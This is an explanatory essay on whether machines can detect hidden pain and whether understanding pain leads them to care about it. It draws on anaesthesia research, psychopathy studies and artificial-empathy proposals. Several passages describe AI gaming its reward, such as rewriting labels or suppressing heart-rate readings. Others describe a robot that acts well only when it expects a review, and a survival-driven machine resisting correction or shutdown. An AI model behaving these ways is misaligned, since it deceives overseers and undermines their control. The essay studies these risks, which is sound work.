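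In Armstrong's toy example, an AI gets rewards for images of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them, and not for unsmiling people with the word "sad". It then learns to change the text and produces unsmiling faces labelled "happy". Armstrong wants the AI to notice that the smile and the word have separated, and to produce several candidates for what its reward was meant to track. For a paralysed patient with amnesia, a machine might have three:

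- Pain is what the body shows, which gives 0.
- Pain is what the patient later reports, which also gives 0.
- Pain is what the patient feels at the time, which gives 8.

All three features fit the everyday cases. A machine can learn from more examples, even unlabelled ones, that the features don't always occur together. Records from isolated-forearm studies would work, since some patients signalled pain and later remembered nothing. But the records can't show which feature people care about.

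Armstrong is fairly optimistic that a machine could at least include the right concept among its candidates. An AI trained on videos of happy people might fill the universe with such videos, because "videos of happy people" fits its training perfectly. He thinks that "happy people" would be a close runner-up for any AI with a good model of the world, though he says he hasn't proved it. Something similar may be true of pain. A language model has probably read accounts by patients who woke up paralysed, so it should be able to represent the possibility that a still, silent patient is in agony.

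In *Training neural networks to detect suffering*, Tobias Baumann imagines training a network on images labelled "suffering", such as war atrocities and factory farms, and "no suffering", such as a library. The network would learn to detect suffering in images rather than learn the abstract concept, and would miss any suffering that doesn't look like its examples. A surgical patient who is paralysed by curare but still in pain might look peaceful, and so more like the library. Baumann suggests checking whether a system trained on images can also recognise suffering in fiction. That would be a better test than trying more images, but a system could pass it by learning how suffering looks and how writers describe it, and still miss the patient's pain.

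Baumann also considers having the machine infer suffering from people's struggles to prevent an outcome. Brian Tomasik objected that the machine could remove their ability to struggle. Baumann's revised test is whether they would struggle if they could. Tomasik replied that it is hard to say which imagined situation counts. If someone attached a recording of "Get away from me" to an electron and played it whenever a negative charge came near, the electron would seem to struggle, but mostly because of the added equipment.

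For surgery, the right test is to imagine how the patient would react without the paralysing drug but with the painkiller. Imagining the patient without either drug would make every operation look like torture. To apply this test, the machine must first be able to distinguish drugs that hide pain from drugs that relieve it. The isolated forearm technique performs the test on real patients by keeping the paralysing drug out of one arm.

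### Making the machine harder to fool

The most important remedy is to have the machine minimise W, how bad the experience is, and treat B and R only as evidence about W. Since W is hidden, the machine needs a model of how each drug affects both the experience and the signs. Suppose the model assigns a patient who has surgery without pain relief a 90% chance of feeling a pain of 8 and a 10% chance of feeling none, so the expected pain is 7.2. A patient given a paralysing drug will lie still whether or not they are in pain, so lying still is no evidence and the estimate stays at 7.2.

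Now suppose the machine gives a painkiller that it thinks has a 50% chance of working. This patient can move, and would lie still 5% of the time with a pain of 8 and always with none. If the patient lies still, the chance that the pain is 8 falls to

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 5%.

The expected pain is then about 0.4, or 1.4 with the side effect, so the machine chooses the painkiller. But this works only if its model of the drugs is correct. The doctors who used curare as an anaesthetic had the wrong model, so they were reassured when their patients lay still.

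Combining several sources helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three measures of pain each have a typical error of 2 points. If the errors are unrelated, averaging the measures reduces the error to 2 / √3 ≈ 1.2. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the error is

2 × √((1 + 2 × 0.8) / 3) ≈ 1.9,

which is hardly better than using one measure. Facial expressions and limb movements both depend on muscles, so a paralysing drug removes them together. Signs of bodily stress, such as a fast pulse, are a better addition. *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* found them in 50% of patients who responded to commands and 2.4% of the others. The machine could still learn to suppress these signs with a drug that slows the heart, if its makers rewarded it for the readings themselves.

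Averaging can also hide a warning. If behaviour and memory both give 0 and bodily stress gives 8, the average is 2.7. A machine that investigated the highest reading would raise more false alarms but would not overlook this patient. Researchers can find out how far to trust each measure by testing it on people who can report their pain. *Nociception and pain assessment during suctioning procedures in mechanically ventilated patients* compared a bodily pain index with the reports of intensive-care patients who could nod or point to a scale. It also used behaviour as a standard, both for these patients and for those who couldn't respond.

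Keeping some uncertainty about what counts as pain also protects the patient. Let p be the probability the machine gives to the candidate "what the patient feels at the time". If paralysis with amnesia scores 0 under both other candidates, its expected penalty is 8p, compared with at most 1 for the painkiller. The machine therefore chooses the painkiller whenever p is more than one in eight. It doesn't need to be sure that felt pain matters, as long as training on B and R leaves p above that threshold. The threshold would be higher for a more harmful painkiller.

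The machine should also ask the patient. Before an operation, it can ask whether pain they won't remember matters to them. Dennett met a few people who said they would accept curare and amnesia, though he thought a bad theory had misled them. During the operation, it can ask the patient to squeeze a hand. A trial at Brugmann University Hospital, *Comparison of Modulations of Motor Brain Activity and SedLine After Median Nerve*, is investigating whether brain waves could show when a patient is trying to move, which might eventually let people signal without a free hand. The man with the sore heel can say "stop", so the robot should avoid giving him any drug that would prevent him from saying it or remembering why he did.

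## Would a machine that understands pain care about it?

The man with the sore heel can say "stop", but this helps him only if the robot gives his pain some weight. Suppose it can scrape the heel at once, which takes 10 minutes and has a badness of 8 for him, or numb it first, which takes 15 minutes and has a badness of 1. It picks the option with the lower score, where

score = minutes taken + k × badness,

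and k is the weight it gives his pain.

| Weight on his pain | Scrape at once | Numb first | Robot's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1 | 18 | 16 | Numb first |
| k = 0 | 10 | 15 | Scrape at once |
| k = −1 | 2 | 14 | Scrape at once |

The robot estimates his pain equally well in all three cases. If k is 0, a more accurate estimate does not change what it does. If k is −1, the robot is a torturer, and a more accurate estimate makes it more dangerous, because with a poor estimate it would sometimes choose a less painful method by mistake.

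Some philosophers would say that the torturer's concept of pain is incomplete. Kahane thinks that feeling pain teaches people why they shouldn't inflict it. Thomas Nagel calls suffering "a bad thing, period, and not just for the sufferer" (quoted in Edelman, 2022, *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI*). But a torturer could agree with Nagel and carry on, since people often do things they believe are wrong. We could define full understanding to include being moved by pain, but the robot's makers would still have to supply that motivation, and they couldn't detect it by testing how well the robot classifies painful cases.

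### Recognising pain without being moved by it

Clinicians associate psychopathy, a personality disorder, with shallow emotions, manipulation and a lack of remorse. They usually assess it with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, which scores each of 20 traits from 0 to 2, and researchers often treat a total of 30 or more as high. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* describes an old idea, the "emotion paradox", that highly psychopathic people understand emotional information but don't use it to guide their behaviour.

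Some evidence about pain fits this idea. *The modulation of somatosensory resonance by psychopathic traits and empathy* found that people with many and few psychopathic traits rated the intensity of pain similarly but reported different levels of concern for others. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) compared 178 prisoners who scored high on psychopathy with 289 who scored low. The high scorers reported less concern for others and less tendency to take another person's point of view. When the team allowed for the overlap between these two measures, only the difference in concern remained. But the men were describing themselves, and a man who rarely takes another person's point of view may still be good at it when he tries.

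Brain scans suggest that a faulty pain system doesn't explain the gap. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) showed 121 prisoners photographs of hands and feet in painful situations, such as a finger caught in a door. Highly psychopathic men had a typical brain response when they imagined the injuries happening to themselves, but an atypical one when they imagined them happening to someone else. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes a study by Meffert and colleagues that had a different result. When psychopathic adults simply watched a hand being hurt, their brain response showed little of the normal overlap with their response to real pain, but the overlap looked normal once the researchers asked them to imagine what the person felt. If Meffert's team is right, these people can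 empathise but don't do so unprompted, much as some language models leave feelings out of their answers until someone asks.

Other research finds a less clear division between understanding and concern. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* combined 42 studies of 7,463 people and found that those with more psychopathic traits were worse at working out what others think and feel. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) cites two meta-analyses that found deficits in both understanding and sharing emotions, with slightly larger deficits in sharing.

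Psychopathic people may not lack empathy. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster* summarises a 2025 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and three colleagues, who found that only 182 of 1,672 results in 66 studies were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 84 if there were no real differences, so the excess could reflect small real effects or researchers trying several analyses and reporting the ones that gave significant results. The more powerful studies found significant effects less often than the weaker ones, which supports the team's doubts about an empathy deficit. Still, non-significant results don't prove there is no difference, and some of the tests were of doubtful quality.

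Ordinary people provide better evidence that someone can recognise pain without minding it. *The social and personality neuroscience of empathy for pain and touch* (Bufalari and Ionta, 2013) describes an experiment in which football fans could make a sacrifice to reduce another fan's pain. Fans who felt sympathy for a supporter of their own team tended to help. Those who thought badly of a rival supporter, and whose brains showed more activity in an area linked to reward, tended not to, even though they presumably knew that a shock or a burn hurts a rival as much as a friend.

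### Does a model that learns values act on them?

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that models can easily learn human values and connect them to their decisions. They expect this to happen well before models are capable enough to threaten humanity, and they find language models' ability to judge moral questions encouraging. If a model already represents the man's pain and the wrongness of causing it needlessly, training only has to link this knowledge to action.

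Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think getting a machine to understand pain was never the hard part. Training a model to predict well will tend to correct false beliefs about what hurts, because they lead to bad predictions, but it does nothing to correct a wrong goal. A robot that cared only about tidy dressings could predict the man's pain perfectly. People on this side of the dispute also object that Belrose and Pope's examples show models evaluating actions rather than caring about the people affected.

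On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that human sympathy had unusual origins. Before our ancestors were clever enough to manage alliances by explicit reasoning, they used their own brains as templates for other people's, and their feelings for friends, partners and children blurred into a general goodwill. Aliens better at mathematics might instead have evolved to favour a relative who shares half their genes over one who shares an eighth, and never felt kinship with strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think raising an AI like a child would give it human sympathy, because the effects of a human upbringing depend on having a human brain.

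Optimists can reply that training can correct goals as well as beliefs. If developers penalize a model whenever it ignores someone's pain, a wrong goal lowers its score as much as a wrong belief does. Training can also refine a goal. A robot that had learned never to hurt anyone would lose points for refusing to clean an infected wound, and would have to learn the exception.

However, a robot that spares the man because it wants high marks gets the same marks as a robot that wants to spare him. Training can't favour the second robot unless it includes cases in which the two behave differently. The makers can add some, such as sessions in which the man praises the robot but later turns out to have been in agony. To do so, they have to think of the cases and find out what he really felt.

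Yudkowsky and Soares compare expecting human-like sympathy in an AI to expecting a robot arm to be full of blood. The comparison also helps their opponents, since a robot arm can lift things without blood, and a machine might likewise care for people without a primate's brain. But nobody can check why a model behaves well as reliably as an engineer can check whether the arm lifts a weight.

*Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila, 2024) separates moral competence, which is understanding human values, from moral agency, which also requires intentions and the ability to make moral decisions. All three chatbots tested in the paper answered correctly when questions explicitly mentioned dignity. In four scenarios where the threat to people's dignity or well-being was only implicit, one of the 12 results was a clear success and two were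 mixed. Today's models are far more capable and would probably do much better. Khamassi and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of understanding, but a model could also know what dignity is and fail to consider it while working on something else.

The moral knowledge in language models is encouraging, because nobody can train a machine to act on a concept it doesn't have. But it is much weaker evidence about what a model will do when sparing someone pain conflicts with something else training has rewarded.

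### Building machines that share pain

Most work on artificial empathy aims to produce the right outward response. Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, define computational empathy as the ability to simulate empathic responses by recognising and responding to emotional states. They trace such work on robots and on-screen characters to the early 1990s. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) warn that machines with only this kind of empathy will tend to behave like sociopaths. They argue that an AI must itself be vulnerable, and fully empathic, to protect human welfare.

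Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested a small version of the idea in a simulation of two agents. Each has high or low energy, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping at every step. Only one agent can reach the food, and it must either eat or pass the food to its partner. It learns to minimise its "drive", a measure of how far its energy is from the desired level. When the agent could see its partner's energy but only its own drive counted, it rarely passed the food. It passed food often when Yoshida and Man changed its drive to

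own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive,

even if it couldn't see when its partner was hungry. An agent with both abilities passed food more selectively, when its partner needed it.

The 0.5 plays the same role as k in the care robot's score. Suppose the agent has high energy, its partner has low energy, and low energy is worse than high energy by an amount L. Passing the food has a 10% chance of leaving the agent with low energy, an expected loss of 0.1L. It also restores the partner's energy, which is worth wL to the agent, where w is the weight on the partner's drive. Looking one step ahead, the agent should pass the food whenever w is above 0.1. If w is 0, it never should, even when it can tell that its partner is starving. The simulation is a good illustration of the difference between knowing and caring, but the programmers produced the caring by choosing the value of w.

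Yoshida and Man also made the agent infer its partner's state from an outward "expression", a set of five numbers. The agent learned what its own expressions meant and read its partner's in the same way. In a version where it had to carry the food along a row of five squares, the pair survived for an average of 2,812 steps when the agent both inferred and shared its partner's state, and 342 when it only inferred it. The agent could read its partner's expressions this way because both agents produced them by the same rule, which is not true of a care robot and an 84-year-old man.

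*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design. The machine's sensors, motors and even decision-making could wear out, and it could "die" by reaching a state from which it can't recover. To avoid dying, it would seek empowerment, roughly the ability to influence a wide range of futures. Cooperation opens up more futures than working alone, so such a machine might learn to protect other agents' abilities and come to treat reliable partners as part of itself. The paper outlines how researchers could simulate this and cites Yoshida and Man's results as support, but nobody has yet built the machine.

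The man with the sore heel does little to widen a robot's options, and a dying patient does even less. Giving people more options also doesn't always reduce their suffering. Morphine may spare a woman with terminal cancer severe pain but leave her able to do less, so a machine that protected only her abilities might withhold it. Christov-Moore and colleagues also suggest linking the machine's internal balance directly to others' distress, which would take account of her pain. But if that link is what makes the machine help her, it isn't clear why the machine would also need to be mortal.

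In *Artificial Pain*, the roboticist Minoru Asada proposes giving robots a pain nervous system and then a counterpart of mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. The robots would begin to feel others' pain, then develop empathy, compassion and a simple morality. So far, Asada's team has built a soft touch sensor that distinguishes rubbing from a hammer blow. According to Science News' *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward ‘feeling’ pain*, researchers have also connected touch sensors to Affetto, a robotic child's head that can signal emotions. Asada calls the moral part of the plan a "story of fantasy" for now. Yue (2022), in *The Making of Imago Hominis*, objects that the first two steps, feeling pain and becoming aware of other people's pain, have no empirical evidence either.

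Even if those steps worked, compassion might not follow. In Asada's plan, a robot that sees someone get hurt recalls a similar injury of its own and acts to reduce that person's pain. But the memory could just as easily make the robot leave the room. The psychopathic prisoners responded normally to the thought of being hurt themselves, and the pain direction that Tagliabue and colleagues found in language models responds to harm to the speaker, not to the user's suffering.

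### Machines that can be hurt

A machine with its own pain may put itself first. In Yoshida and Man's simulation, the agent's own hunger counts twice as much as its partner's, so if both are hungry, an agent looking one step ahead should eat. Similarly, Bufalari and Ionta report that when people are in pain, their brains can respond less to other people's pain. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that a machine motivated to survive might resist being corrected or shut down. But they argue that a powerful machine with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction because it shares our priorities. Agents with the same priorities can still compete, though, as two people might in a lifeboat with enough water for one.

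The machine might also suffer. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a global moratorium on synthetic phenomenology, the creation of conscious experience in machines. As Edelman explains, Metzinger starts from the principle that all sentient beings, and only they, have moral standing. He defines suffering as a state that we don't want to experience if we have any choice. A conscious machine with unpleasant states that it can't escape would meet this definition, and its makers would be to blame. Artificial empathy seems to require such states, because a robot that could switch off its distress at the man's pain could feel better without helping him.

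Edelman uses a video game to illustrate what would make a machine's distress real. A player can ignore a falling health bar, but not if the game is connected to their vital organs. The energy level in Yoshida and Man's simulation is presumably more like the health bar, and it was enough to make the agent share its food. If a weighted number is enough, researchers can get the helpful behaviour without risking suffering. But if the behaviour requires felt distress, the proposals depend on creating machines that can suffer, which Metzinger wants to prohibit.

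Edelman quotes Metzinger as saying that suffering is functionally necessary for autonomous self-motivation and truly intelligent behaviour, which is a reason to fear that a machine would need to feel distress. Edelman also cites simulations in which agents with both good and bad states were better motivated than those with good states alone. But those simulations don't show that the bad states must be felt, and a care robot doesn't need to invent its own goals. Edelman and Agarwal have explored whether a conscious AI could work well without suffering, though Edelman doubts it could.

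### Training concern without pain

The alternative is to train the machine to take people's pain into account without giving it pain of its own. The makers would base the robot's reward on how the man actually fares, including how much the scraping hurts him, and would not give it a body whose survival competes with his. Christov-Moore and colleagues want care to arise from a machine's own condition rather than be imposed from outside, but in the simulation they cite, the programmers imposed the 0.5.

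People don't always need to share someone's pain to relieve it. Bufalari and Ionta describe research in which acupuncturists' brains responded less than usual to other people's pain, apparently because too much distress would get in the way of helping. This suggests that more shared distress doesn't always mean better care, but it doesn't show that a machine could learn concern without ever feeling pain, because acupuncturists have felt pain themselves.

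A machine trained this way could also be more impartial. Asada's *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots* (2019) lists stages through which empathy might develop in a robot, ending with control of emotion towards in-groups and out-groups. A robot that copied human empathy closely might also copy the football fans' indifference to their rivals. If its makers instead trained the weight k directly, they could at least try to make it the same for every patient, although biased ratings could still teach the robot favouritism.

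The makers would still have to find out whether the robot wants to spare the man or only wants good marks. They could run pairs of sessions that differ only in whether the robot expects a review. If it numbs his heel only when it expects a review, it has learned to please the reviewers. If it numbs his heel both times, it may care about his pain, or it may have guessed that it was being tested.
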